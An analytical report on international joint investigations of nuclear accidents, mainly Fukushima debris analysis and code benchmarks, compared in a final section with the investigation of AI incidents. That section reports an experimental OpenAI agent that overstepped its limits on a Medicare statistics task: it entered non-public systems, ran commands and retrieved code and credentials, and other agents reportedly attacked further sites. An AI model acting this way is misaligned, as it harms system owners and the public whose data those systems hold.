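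TCOFF-2 is improving the data behind calculations like this. Its 12 member organisations are following research on uranium, zirconium and oxygen at high temperatures, and on how iron and zirconium oxides behave in a substitute for melted concrete at 1,400 °C. One of the project's five tasks is to measure what water dissolves out of damaged fuel. In May 2025 the project was due to end in 2026, according to the NEA's *TCOFF-2 project members review work, hold technical tour to Shimane-3 station*, but it now runs until 2027. The NEA plans to hold the next review meeting in Aix-en-Provence, France, in February 2027.

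### The laboratory round-robin

If two laboratories report different compositions for two pieces of debris, either the pieces or the laboratories' measurements may differ. The Three Mile Island vessel project could not tell which was the cause for one of its most disputed steel samples, because each laboratory had a different piece. PreADES recommended a round-robin on material from earlier melting experiments, partly to measure disagreement between laboratories and partly to give them practice in transporting and preparing samples before any real debris arrived.

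FACE organised the exercise with simulated debris. The NEA names ten participants: Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute, JAEA, the Argonne and Idaho laboratories in the United States, the European Commission's research centre in Karlsruhe, two sites of the French atomic energy commission, the UK National Nuclear Laboratory and the Czech research centre CVŘež. At a symposium in January 2024, American researchers already had preliminary findings, while the Japanese presented a plan and earlier tests, according to the NEA. The French described a project on samples in which melted oxides had reacted with concrete.

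The members were to discuss the final results in May 2025. The NEA's public accounts do not give the spread of the results or describe any later change in procedure, so outsiders cannot yet judge how closely the ten agree.

A smaller exercise gives some idea of what to expect. In *Prototypic corium analysis*, three laboratories used electron microscopes to measure the composition of a sample from an experiment with melted fuel and concrete. The uncertainty for metals was about 10 per cent of the measured value. For oxygen, the results differed by up to 25 per cent, although two of the laboratories had very similar results.

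An error of 10 per cent is tolerable for many purposes. Measured this way, the coarse crystals in the first Unit 2 sample contained about twice as many zirconium atoms as uranium atoms. If each measurement is independently uncertain by 10 per cent, the ratio is uncertain by about 14 per cent and lies between roughly 1.7 and 2.3, so zirconium atoms still outnumber uranium atoms. An error of 25 per cent in oxygen is more serious because the amount of oxygen helps show how much of the metal reacted with steam.

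The round-robin also leaves out some of the most important laboratories. Its ten participants do not include two Japanese companies that have analysed the real debris alongside JAEA.

### Uranium-bearing particles

Researchers had tiny particles of fuel debris before anyone retrieved a larger piece. IRID (2021), the Japanese research institute for decommissioning, reports uranium-containing particles on inspection equipment and in deposits from inside the containments. Members of PreADES, ARC-F and TCOFF set up a joint task force to study how the particles had formed, and FACE continued the work.

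The particles could have formed in at least three ways: droplets may have splashed from the melt and solidified, uranium may have evaporated from very hot fuel and condensed as it cooled, or fragments may have broken off debris that was already solid. Composition can help distinguish these. In steam, zirconium oxide evaporates much less readily than uranium, so a particle that condensed from vapour should contain little zirconium, whereas a droplet or fragment could contain a lot. A rounded shape would make a droplet more likely than a fragment. The NEA describes the task as a study of plausible mechanisms and does not say which the evidence favours.

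How the particles formed affects what researchers can learn from them about the accident. A solidified droplet would be a tiny sample of the melt, but a particle that condensed from vapour would mainly be evidence of how hot the fuel was and what gases surrounded it. Either could have drifted far from where it formed.

Studying the particles was also useful practice for analysing the fuel debris. In February 2024, *X-ray analysis for radioactive particles from Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant*, by Kobayashi, Kobata and colleagues, described the first synchrotron experiment on particles from Unit 2 at SPring-8, a large X-ray facility in western Japan. The team used a beam a thousandth of a millimetre wide to measure the particles' elements, chemical state and crystal structure at the same time, without destroying them. JAEA later took fragments of the debris to the same facility.

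### Two grains from Unit 2

TEPCO began the first retrieval in September 2024, using a device like a fishing rod with a claw at the end. It had to replace a failed camera, according to Insurance Journal, and the piece it retrieved was much smaller than the planned 3 grams. TEPCO completed the work on 7 November (The Japan Times, 2024) and took a second piece the following April. The figures below come from the November 2025 report and from JAEA and TEPCO's *Non-destructive analysis results of the second fuel debris sample* (2025).

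| | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived at JAEA | 12 November 2024 | 25 April 2025 |
| Mass (grams) | 0.693 | 0.187 |
| Size (millimetres) | 9 × 7 | 5 × 4 |
| Gamma dose rate (millisieverts an hour) | 8 | 0.3 |
| Distance from the centre of the pedestal (metres) | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Height above the pedestal floor (metres) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Elements on the surface | Uranium, zirconium, iron, chromium, nickel and oxygen, with some silicon, calcium and aluminium | The same six main elements, but no silicon, calcium or aluminium |

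JAEA received both samples at its Oarai institute, where staff broke them up with a 250-gram steel rod. Pieces of the first went to JAEA's Nuclear Science Research Institute, its team at SPring-8 and two companies, Nippon Nuclear Fuel Development and MHI Nuclear Development Corporation. The second was too small to share among as many laboratories, so MHI's laboratory did further work on the first instead. All of these laboratories are in Japan, and the reports do not mention any debris going abroad, though according to the NEA, Japan recognises a responsibility to share its results with foreign experts.

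MHI's laboratory dissolved about a tenth of a gram of the first sample. The sample was about 45 per cent uranium, 23 per cent zirconium, 10 per cent iron, 4 per cent chromium and 1 per cent nickel by mass, and most of the rest was oxygen. Calculated from these masses, about 26 per cent of the five metals' atoms were uranium, 35 per cent were zirconium and 38 per cent were iron, chromium or nickel. The sample showed little sign of concrete, since it was only 0.22 per cent calcium and less than 0.9 per cent silicon by mass. Even these small amounts may have come from seawater, paint or insulation rather than concrete.

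JAEA and TEPCO's earlier report of the same title (2025), published in July, compares fragments of the first sample that different laboratories had dissolved. Three laboratories, using two kinds of mass spectrometer, all found that about 1.9 per cent of the uranium was uranium-235. Their agreement on separate fragments is good evidence that the measurement is right and that this grain was well mixed. But the share of uranium among the main metals varied between a solid block and the powder that came off during crushing. JAEA and TEPCO think the powder contained more of the sample's fine-grained material. A third laboratory's microscope measurements support this, because the fine-grained material it measured was close in composition to the powder.

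The first sample contained about a thousandth as much caesium-137 as the average for the core, whereas some of the debris at Three Mile Island had kept up to 22 per cent of its caesium. JAEA and TEPCO think the caesium boiled off. Caesium also dissolves easily, so 13 years of contact with water may have removed some of what remained. Either way, europium-154 and cobalt-60 account for more of the gamma radiation from such debris than clean-up planners would have expected.

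Europium and curium-244 occurred in roughly the same proportion to uranium as in the whole core. JAEA and TEPCO hope to use the radiation from these two to estimate how much uranium a container of debris holds without opening it. Europium is a rare earth, though, so the warning about rare earths from Three Mile Island applies. The method should work better on a full container than on a tiny fragment, where one type of crystal may dominate.

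### How the first sample formed

Nippon Nuclear Fuel Development cut one fragment open and measured what the cut surface consisted of:

- 56 per cent was a very fine mixture of oxides of uranium, zirconium, iron and chromium, along with specks of metal.
- 20 per cent was coarse crystals of zirconium and uranium oxide, some of them hundreds of thousandths of a millimetre across.
- 19 per cent was pores.
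- 4 per cent was larger pieces of iron–nickel metal.

The coarse crystals sit inside the fine mixture, as the phase diagram would predict if they solidified first. From this and the composition, JAEA and TEPCO reconstructed four stages:

1. Fuel and zirconium parts melted together in the core. A mixture like the sample's needs at least about 1,900 °C to melt.
2. The melt flowed down and picked up steel from the structures beneath the core. Steam oxidised much of the metal. Chromium and iron react more readily than nickel, which explains why the surviving metal is an alloy of iron and nickel.
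3. As the melt cooled, it became a slurry of solid crystals in iron-rich liquid, which finished solidifying at about 1,350 °C.
4. Layers with a different structure formed on the outside later. They contain a nickel hydroxide, and the uranium and iron near the surface are more oxidised than those inside.

The first stage gives a minimum temperature. Many accident studies assume that mixed fuel and zirconium oxides have to reach about 2,500 °C to melt, but this debris could have formed without getting that hot. It could also have been hotter earlier, since melting destroys existing crystals.

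Other evidence supports the idea of a fairly cool slurry. Camera images showed no significant damage to steel supports below the vessel, so JAEA and TEPCO think the material was not far above 1,450 °C, the melting point of stainless steel, when it reached the pedestal. The aluminium in the sample may come from insulation under the vessel, some of which seems to have fallen onto a platform below.

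The phase diagram is weaker support, because almost any melt within the assumed range of iron oxide would solidify in the same order. The diagram also treats zirconium as uranium, although the sample contains more zirconium than uranium. JAEA and TEPCO call the temperature assessment tentative, and it gives no cooling times. Laboratories could find those by melting similar mixtures and cooling them at known rates, as they did with steel for the Three Mile Island project.

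The ratio of plutonium to uranium was only about half the core average, although neodymium and gadolinium matched it. Plutonium's behaviour depends on how much oxygen is available, so the low ratio may be a clue to how the debris formed. It may also be a measurement error, and the laboratory plans to check it.

### One part in a billion

The two samples weigh 0.88 grams together. The Japan Times (2024) gives the total amount of debris in the three reactors as about 880 tonnes, so the laboratories have had

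0.88 / (880 × 10⁶) = 10⁻⁹

or one part in a billion. The total is only an estimate, but even if it were wrong by a factor of two, the fraction would still be tiny.

Even a tiny sample can be representative if the debris is uniform. If the debris varies from place to place, it also matters how the sample was chosen. Early measurements suggest that it does vary. The first sample gave off about 12 millisieverts an hour per gram and the second about 1.6, a sevenfold difference between two places about a metre apart, assuming that JAEA measured both at a similar distance.

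Some conclusions need only one genuine sample. The grains prove that fuel reached the pedestal of Unit 2 and that at least some of it had mixed with steel. They also show that some of the debris is weak enough to crush by hand. But they provide very little evidence about what else is there. If a share p of the debris is of a different kind, such as very hard lumps, the chance that n random samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

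| Share of the debris that is different | Chance that two samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 5 |
| 20% | 64% | 14 |
| 10% | 81% | 29 |
| 1% | 98% | 299 |

Two samples are even worse at establishing an average. The usual 95 per cent range for an average is

mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the samples and t is a factor that depends on their number. For two samples t is 12.7. Suppose the first sample contained 45 per cent uranium and another 35 per cent. The range for the average would be 40 ± 64 per cent, which is no information at all. With ten samples that varied to the same extent, it would be about ± 5 percentage points.

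Both calculations assume random sampling, but the actual samples are less representative. The two grains came from nearby spots in one reactor, so they are likely to resemble each other more than two random pieces would. They cannot represent Unit 1, where the melt eroded much more concrete. TEPCO could also collect only what its claw could pick up. *A telescoping robot retrieves fuel debris* (Marcus, 2026) notes that a probe in 2019 could grip and move some deposits in the pedestal but had more difficulty with others.

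This selection particularly affects the finding that the debris is easy to crush, because a small loose piece is more likely to be crumbly than a solid mass that the claw could not move. The first sample is weak because it is full of pores and has no large lumps of the very hard boron compounds that were a concern in the first Fukushima benchmark. In tests on Three Mile Island debris, areas with iron and chromium oxides between the grains were also softer, with a hardness of 3.4 gigapascals, against 11 to 13 for the main oxide. JAEA and TEPCO reasonably limit their conclusion to debris with the same structure. The choice of tools depends on how much of the debris has that structure, which cannot be determined from the samples.

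Uranium enrichment is the most promising basis for a wider conclusion about the debris. Before the accident, enrichment ranged from less than 1 to about 4 per cent uranium-235 across the core. The sample's 1.9 per cent is close to the average for the whole core, as are its proportions of plutonium, neodymium and gadolinium isotopes. Fuel melting and mixing over a large area would explain this, but the grain could also have come from fuel that happened to be near the average. The other isotopes add less support for mixing than they seem to, because most of them also depend on how heavily the fuel had been used. If all the debris were like this sample, engineers could plan for a lower enrichment and design simpler protection against a chain reaction. JAEA and TEPCO say they need samples from a much wider area before they can tell whether it is.

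### The next retrieval

In August 2026 JAEA and TEPCO reported the detailed analysis of the second sample in *試験的取り出し１回目・２回目で取得された燃料デブリサンプルの分析結果について*, whose title refers to the samples from both trial retrievals. *Analysis of fuel debris obtained from inside the pedestal of Unit 2*, presented by Banjarnahor, Nakamura and colleagues at a conference in September, described dissolving a sample from the second retrieval completely with sodium peroxide and comparing it with the first, to help assess how much the debris varies. Sodium peroxide worked better than the acid used at MHI's laboratory, which had left about 5 per cent of its fragment undissolved. All six talks in the session, *1F fuel debris 2*, came from JAEA and TEPCO.

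On 2 October 2026, TEPCO put a robotic arm into the containment of Unit 2, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). Over about six months, the arm is to cut away rails and cables with water jets, map the space in three dimensions and film the bottom of the reactor vessel. TEPCO expects to resume removing debris in 2027 and to collect several grams.

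Five grams of debris would be several times as much as the laboratories have had so far, but its usefulness will depend mainly on where it comes from. A single lump would allow more tests on the same kind of debris, while ten half-gram pieces from different parts of the pedestal would give the first real measure of how much the debris varies.

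## What made the joint analyses work, and where they fell short

The joint projects had similar legal forms but differed in who controlled the evidence, how much money they had and how much they published. The table compares the six that dealt directly with the two accidents. It leaves out the two TCOFF projects, which mainly supplied chemical data. A dash means the operating agent is unclear.

| Project | Proposed by | Who held the evidence | Operating agent | Members | Period | Budget | Published |
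|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMI-VIP | NRC | The plant's owner, then laboratories in eight countries | NRC | 11 countries | 1988–1993 | $9 million | Full technical reports, 1994 |
| BSAF phase 1 | Japan's energy agency | TEPCO and the reactor makers | JAEA | 8 countries | 2012–2015 | €160,000 | Summary report, 2016 |
| BSAF phase 2 | Japan's energy agency | TEPCO and the reactor makers | IAE | 11 countries | 2015–2018 | €270,000 | Summary report, 2021 |
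| PreADES | NEA expert group | TEPCO, but nobody had retrieved debris yet | – | 7 countries and the European Commission | 2017–2021 | €275,000 | Summary report, 2024 |
| ARC-F | NEA expert group | Japanese organisations, on public websites | – | 12 countries | 2019–2021 | €495,000 | Papers; final report still forthcoming in October 2025 |
| FACE | Members of PreADES and ARC-F | TEPCO and other Japanese organisations | JAEA | 12 countries and the European Commission | 2022–2026 | €717,175 | Papers and accounts of meetings |

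PreADES and ARC-F grew out of the near-term research proposals in NEA (2021), the work of an expert group on safety research after Fukushima.

According to Rubin and Beckjord (1994), in *Three Mile Island*, each of the eleven countries in the vessel project appointed one member to a Management Board, which approved the budget and divided the tasks among the countries. The NRC, as operating agent, carried out the board's decisions. It had also proposed and co-sponsored the project, and Rubin and Beckjord both worked for it. But the other countries held ten of the eleven seats, so on paper the NRC could not decide the programme alone.

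For Fukushima, Japanese organisations filled these roles. JAEA was the operating agent for the first phase of the benchmark and the IAE for the second. Both also entered their own codes in the comparison.

### What the budgets leave out

The plant's owner covered the cost of the 30 days of access to the reactor, and the vessel project paid only the extra cost of cutting and removing the samples. Even this came to about $4.5 million for 31 pieces of steel, nozzle and guide tube, or roughly $145,000 each. The project could not afford to extend the 30 days. It also benefited from the Department of Energy's earlier research on the core, which had a separate budget.

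The Fukushima budgets are small because the members paid for most of the work themselves. BSAF phase 2 had an official budget of 270,000 euros for three years. If its eleven countries had shared this equally, each would have paid about 25,000 euros, far less than the salary of one analyst over that time. If each of the fourteen partners that did the analyses had one person working on it full time, at 100,000 euros a year, their work would have cost 4.2 million euros, about 16 times the official budget. These staffing and salary figures are invented, but any realistic ones would give a total well above the budget.

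The projects also paid nothing for TEPCO's inspections, although the second phase depended on them. The thirtyfold difference in the table therefore doesn't measure how much cheaper it is to simulate an accident than to cut up a reactor vessel. Budgets for other NEA work can include more. Under its agreement on irradiation experiments, for example, the NEA counts contributions in kind as part of an experiment's budget.

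### Why the hosts agreed

The NRC wanted to learn from Three Mile Island how much protection a reactor vessel gives in a meltdown. The Department of Energy's programme had shown that water could stop a severe accident inside the vessel, but it had produced no figure for how close the vessel came to failing. The NRC could use such a figure in regulating other reactors.

The owner's reasons are less clear. It had already worked with the NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute in a group called GEND, which gave it technical and financial help with the clean-up. Crews had to empty the vessel anyway. Both facts probably made it easier for the owner to agree to a month of sampling.

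Cost-sharing was a stronger motive at Three Mile Island than at Fukushima. The vessel project would have cost each country about $820,000 if split equally, although the actual shares may have differed.

Japan's main reason for taking part was the clean-up. Its energy agency was already promoting a research plan for dismantling Fukushima Daiichi, which included working out how the accidents had unfolded and where the fuel was. Foreign subscriptions were tiny compared with the cost of the clean-up, but the foreign analysts' unpaid work was valuable. The NEA says it based FACE on "Japanese needs" as well as the expected needs of its partners. In June 2026 Toyoshi Fuketa, of Japan's decommissioning body, still argued that the clean-up needed international co-operation because it was at an early stage, according to Adnkronos' *Int'l Workshop on Fukushima Nuclear Accident Held 15 Years On*.

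Both hosts could also expect people to trust a joint result more. Rubin and Beckjord write that independent examinations of the steel added credibility to the vessel project. The NEA expects, in its report on BSAF phase 2, that TEPCO's collaboration will improve public confidence in Japanese nuclear plants over time. This motive gives a host a good reason to admit outsiders, but also a reason to prefer those who are unlikely to embarrass it.

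### What the members got

Fukushima gave the members a rare test of their codes. Before 2011, analysts had studied Three Mile Island more than any other accident, but it involved a different type of reactor. Analysts needed time to learn details of the Fukushima design that earlier studies had rarely covered, such as the structures under the core and how the steam-driven pumps worked. The NEA counts the resulting group of trained specialists among the benchmark's main benefits, because they can apply what they learned to existing plants and new designs.

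Joint projects in general also serve to train people. The NEA credits them with maintaining expertise and tools in the participating countries. Spain's nuclear regulator, the CSN, lists its agreement to join ARC-F under its research programme on severe accidents.

The members improved their codes, but the benchmark did not strictly validate them, because the inputs were fitted and the codes overestimated the erosion in Unit 1.

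Countries evidently thought membership was worthwhile. Of the eight that joined the benchmark in 2012, all except Russia were members of FACE ten years later. Subscriptions were low, though, so the benefits need not have been large.

### Who can see the results

Even after the usual three years of confidentiality, only people professionally affiliated with organisations in Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) member countries can request the results from the Data Bank, according to NEA (2023). For the Fukushima benchmark, the NEA also requires approval before each release. The Data Bank did not file the phase 1 data until November 2020, six years after the teams' final meeting. It filed the phase 2 data in March 2021, three years after the project ended.

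The waiting period gives countries a reason to join and pay, because if the results were free immediately, each country could wait for others to do the work. This argument is reasonable for an expensive experiment but weaker for the Fukushima projects, where the subscription was a small part of the cost and members also gained experience that reading the results later could not provide.

The vessel project published its results faster and in more detail than the Fukushima projects. It ended in March 1993, held an open forum in Boston that October and published full technical reports by the following spring. The NEA published the PreADES summary two and a half years after that project ended, and the ARC-F report had still not been published almost four years after ARC-F ended.

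Summaries also give outsiders less to check. The published benchmark summary contains neither the input files nor the teams' individual reports, so nobody could use it to rerun a calculation. By contrast, anyone can take the strength of the Three Mile Island steel from the published tests and recalculate when it should have torn.

Commercial secrecy was one of the difficulties. In phase 1, Hitachi supplied proprietary data on Unit 1, and Toshiba supplied it for Units 2 and 3. ARC-F's databases avoided this difficulty because they held only public information, but they therefore left out anything that TEPCO and the other Japanese organisations had chosen not to publish.

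### What other countries added

Whether outsiders made a difference depends on what the host would have found without them.

In the **vessel project**, the United States would have found the hot spot by itself. The Idaho laboratory had already examined the samples, and Diercks and Neimark report that the later results generally agreed with its findings. The European laboratories did many of the strength tests, but they mostly repeated Idaho's work, which made it much less likely that one laboratory's mistake would go unnoticed. Their main new findings were the disputed signs of heating in samples F-5 and M-11, which would have been missed without them.

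Most of the foreign work went into examining samples, which was already the strongest part of the project. Seven laboratories examined sample E-8, while the Idaho laboratory and the University of Wisconsin did the much less certain calculation of how close the vessel came to failing. A competing calculation by a European team would probably have been more useful than another examination of E-8.

The first Fukushima benchmark allows a more direct test. The NEA calls it "a sort of blind test", because the teams did not yet know the state of the reactors. The next table shows the results of the Japanese and foreign teams separately.

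| | Japanese teams | Foreign teams | What inspections later showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 vessel | 2 failed | 6 failed | Failed |
| Unit 2 vessel | 1 failed, 2 held | 2 failed, 3 held | Failed |
| Unit 3 vessel | 2 failed | 4 failed, 3 held | Failed |

The foreign teams did no better than the Japanese ones. At Unit 3 they made the overall result less accurate, since both Japanese simulations correctly predicted that the vessel would fail. But with only two simulations, the Japanese teams might have become too confident in an answer that happened to be right. The foreign teams showed that experienced analysts could still reach the opposite conclusion. Two of the four Japanese teams used American codes, so Japan was already benefiting from foreign work without needing a joint project.

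More teams add little if they tend to make the same mistakes. If n estimates are equally uncertain and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as good as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With an invented correlation of 0.5, eight teams are worth about 1.8 independent estimates, and fourteen are worth only about 1.9. One equally uncertain estimate with unrelated errors would add a whole one. In BSAF phase 2, seven of the fourteen partners used versions of MELCOR, and all the teams that simulated the reactors relied on plant data from TEPCO.

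The German estimate of the release in BSAF phase 2 was much closer to being independent, and it is the best example of something Japan would otherwise have lacked. It supported the Japanese estimate and, although it divided the release between reactors only roughly, it cast serious doubt on the IAE's result that almost no caesium had escaped from Unit 2. However, the decisive evidence on whether the vessels had failed came from TEPCO's cameras, which no foreign code could have replaced.

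PreADES identified suitable laboratories outside Japan, but so far only Japanese laboratories have reported results on the retrieved debris.

The **ARC-F** exercise on concrete erosion needed several teams because its purpose was to find out why they had disagreed, but it did not correct the error they shared.

FACE gave Japan access to specialists with relevant experience. At the January 2024 meeting, Ukrainian members described how they monitor melted fuel at Chernobyl, according to NEA's *Experts discuss insights from the Fukushima Daiichi accident and fuel debris analyses* (2024). But Japan's regulator got Argonne's explanation of the bare steel in Unit 1 by meeting directly with American experts, without going through FACE.

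FACE's round-robin is harder to judge without figures for how well the laboratories agreed. Laboratories from Canada, Czechia, Japan, South Korea and Britain presented results in May 2025, according to NEA's *Shaping future research on the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant accident* (2025). They also discussed the difficulty of cutting debris and how it releases radioactive dust.

### Conflicts of interest

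TEPCO supplied the accident timeline, the plant data and the decay heat for the benchmark while other investigators were examining its conduct. Nobody else had this information, but an error in the timeline, whether deliberate or not, could have affected every simulation. Inspections have since provided a check on some of the results. The German team chose not to use the plant's records, but its estimate was not entirely independent of TEPCO, which had taken some of the radiation readings at the site. The estimate's agreement with readings from farther away is therefore important. There is no sign that TEPCO falsified the inputs to the benchmark. The documented problems were missing information and long delays.

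The participants also came mostly from the nuclear sector. They included state research institutes and regulators, as well as organisations closer to industry, such as the Electric Power Research Institute and Russia's Rosatom. Several were judging codes they had developed themselves. The IAE had the most obvious conflict of interest, because it co-ordinated the comparison and its staff helped write the reports, while its own code was one of those being compared.

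Few people outside the sector could have done this work, and the participants did not all have the same interests. Regulators, for example, have reason to look for weaknesses that a plant owner might prefer to ignore. The participants also published some unflattering results. The phase 2 report calls the predicted erosion unrealistic, describes how much the results depended on the user, and criticises the IAE's own model of the Unit 2 building. Still, a review by specialists with no code in the comparison would have been useful.

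Leaving responsibility out of the projects had practical advantages. A company is more likely to share its records if analysts will not use them to assign blame, and laboratories can study steel without settling a legal dispute. But the separate inquiries into responsibility ended long before the physical evidence was complete, and none of the joint projects was assigned to revisit their conclusions. New evidence about when a core began to melt, for example, could change the assessment of an operator's decision.

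The separation is also somewhat artificial. According to the NEA, participants in the June 2026 workshop stressed that nuclear accidents are social as well as technical events, and that independent regulators and public trust are essential to safety. The simulations could not examine these social factors.

The phase 2 report also describes dispelling "unwarranted fear" of nuclear technology as a benefit and a worthy ambition. It argues that climate change makes it more important for the nuclear industry to demonstrate its competence. This aim is a problem in an accident analysis because readers may suspect that the analysts favoured reassuring conclusions. The report claims that the project improved public confidence, but it cites no study of public opinion.

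In the report's defence, it states this aim openly and lists it among the project's effects, not its formal objectives. There is also little sign that the aim distorted the calculations. Most of the codes predicted more damage to the concrete than inspectors had found, whereas analysts trying to reassure the public would be expected to predict less. The greater risk is that the aim biases how the NEA interprets and presents the results. For example, the NEA describes phase 2 as much more robust than phase 1, even though the teams had learned some of the answers between the two phases.

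### The two reports on Chernobyl

The international analysis of the April 1986 Chernobyl explosion shows the risk of having little except the host country's account. Soviet experts presented their explanation at a meeting in Vienna that August. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, based its report, INSAG-1, on that explanation and published it within weeks. The report mentioned weaknesses in the reactor's design but mostly blamed the operators, who had supposedly broken a series of rules during a test.

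INSAG substantially revised this account in 1992, in INSAG-7, after new information showed that the reactor's design was much more important than the first report suggested. The control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. When the operators inserted the rods from their highest position to shut the reactor down, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs neutrons more strongly than graphite, so the power there could rise before it fell. Soviet specialists had observed this effect in 1983 at a similar reactor in Lithuania, but nobody had corrected the design or properly warned the operators at Chernobyl.

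INSAG-7 also withdrew some of the accusations against the operators. For example, INSAG-1 had treated running the reactor at low power as a violation, but the rules of the time did not forbid it. INSAG still criticised the operators for other actions, including running the reactor with too few control rods in the core.

INSAG-1 was written in a short time, without the freedom to examine the reactor or question witnesses. By contrast, the vessel project gave foreign laboratories steel from the vessel to examine. The Fukushima benchmark was closer to INSAG's position in 1986, since TEPCO supplied both the timeline and the plant data. For Fukushima, however, robots, radiation monitors and Japanese inquiries later provided evidence that could contradict TEPCO.

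The main correction to the account of the Chernobyl accident came from within the Soviet Union. INSAG-7 relied heavily on two new Soviet reports, one of them by a commission working for the country's nuclear safety regulator. An international group may therefore have to wait until people in the country where the accident happened are free to investigate and publish.

Physical evidence would also have solved only part of the problem. With accurate design data, foreign analysts could have calculated the effect of the control rods, but they could have learned only from documents and witnesses that specialists had known about it since 1983. The NEA's projects on Three Mile Island and Fukushima were not designed to collect that kind of evidence.

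### Russia, China and Ukraine

A country can join an NEA project without being a member of the agency. Russia became a member in 2013, shortly after the first Fukushima benchmark began with Russian teams taking part. China has never been a member, but the NEA lists it as a participant in BSAF phase 2. The NEA also lists both countries in ARC-F, which ended in December 2021, but neither is in FACE.

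FACE has no Russian members. The NEA has not specifically explained why, but the obvious reason is that it had suspended Russia before the project began in July 2022. The Council of the OECD suspended Russia and Belarus from the organisation's bodies on 8 March 2022 in response to Russia's attack on Ukraine, according to OECD (2022). Interfax's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended* (2022) reports that the NEA suspended Russia's membership on 11 April, with effect from 11 May. The NEA's *Member countries* still lists Russia as suspended.

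There is no comparable explanation for China's absence. Its lack of NEA membership cannot be the whole reason, because Ukraine is not a member either and takes part in FACE. China may have withdrawn, or the other members may not have wanted it, but the public record supports neither over the other. Its absence may have made little difference to the calculations, since no Chinese organisation did any of the phase 2 analyses.

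When Russia left, the benchmark lost SOCRAT, a code that no other country had used in it. In phase 1, SOCRAT was one of only three codes whose simulations had the Unit 2 vessel fail, even though the Russian team had worked without the proprietary plant data. SOCRAT was wrong about Unit 3, so its Unit 2 result does not show that it was better than the other codes. But half of the teams already use MELCOR, so losing a different code weakened the comparison more than losing a MELCOR team would have.

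## Joint investigation of AI incidents

No AI incident appears to have had an investigation like the NEA's, in which several countries worked on the same accident and compared their results. As of the end of 2026, the company that developed a model usually investigates the model's failures itself, because it holds the model and the records of what the model did. Governments depend largely on what the company tells them, and journalists and independent researchers look for traces the model left on the internet. The best-documented example is the breach of an Australian government website in June 2026.

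### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, runs a website where anyone can generate statistics on medical services and spending. During training and testing, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, asked an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as opening web pages and running commands) how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account of the incident. The model was experimental, for internal use only, and lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. When it had trouble finding the figure, it gained access to non-public parts of the service and read system information and source code there as it kept looking. OpenAI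 found no evidence that it had seen anyone's medical records.

The breach happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI did not notice at the time. In July another of its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI then began reviewing billions of earlier runs. Its security team had documented the Australian breach by 12 August.

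OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not ask it for details until 22 September, twelve days after the email, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI incidents.

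OpenAI's account also changed. The September email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys that give access to a system). The statement that Gibson reproduces, from less than three weeks later, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but an outsider with only the email would have underestimated how serious the breach was and had no way to check.

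### Rival accounts without the logs

*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs by late September. Outsiders tried to reconstruct the incident without them. Martin's news organisation, Recorded Future News, examined archived copies of the portal's code and found that the site had directed visitors to an entrance that needed no login, so the agent may have only followed the site's directions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the event was a hack in the normal sense.

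The archived code is evidence about the portal, but the copy that the article links to dates from April 2025, 14 months before the breach, and it does not record what the agent did after entering. OpenAI later said that the model had run commands and retrieved internal files, which makes an innocent explanation less likely, though this account also comes from OpenAI, which holds the logs. The dispute is similar to the one over whether the Unit 3 vessel at Fukushima had failed, except that here the evidence needed to settle it already existed.

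Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, used public records of web activity to trace agents that researchers had linked to OpenAI. According to Martin, Transluce found that the agents had used real attack techniques against other sites in May and June while doing ordinary research tasks. The sites included another Australian health agency and an American university library. OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating, and that its review would take months. Transluce's work is useful because it did not depend on OpenAI's records, much as the German estimate of the Fukushima release did not depend on the plant's records. But Transluce could find only activity that appeared in public records.

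The table lists who examined the Medicare incident.

| Investigator | Main evidence | What it made public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model and the agent's logs | A summary of events at four Australian websites |
| Services Australia | Its own portal | Emails and messages, after a senator's request |
| Government review | Not published | 18 recommendations, without the findings |
| Parliamentary inquiry | Testimony from OpenAI | Public hearing |
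| Recorded Future News | Archived copies of the portal | An article |
| Transluce | Public records of web activity | An analysis |

### Australia's response

On 24 September the government published the terms of a rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review would assess whether Australia's laws, agencies and information-sharing were adequate for a cyber incident involving AI. It would cover reporting duties, penalties and the security of government networks, but not why the model had exceeded its task. Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered and whose staff had been slow to read the email, helped with the review. The agency's knowledge was necessary, but the agency had an interest in the result, as TEPCO did at Fukushima.

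OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company offered to help develop practical ways for companies and governments to identify and disclose such behaviour. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The company admitted that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)).

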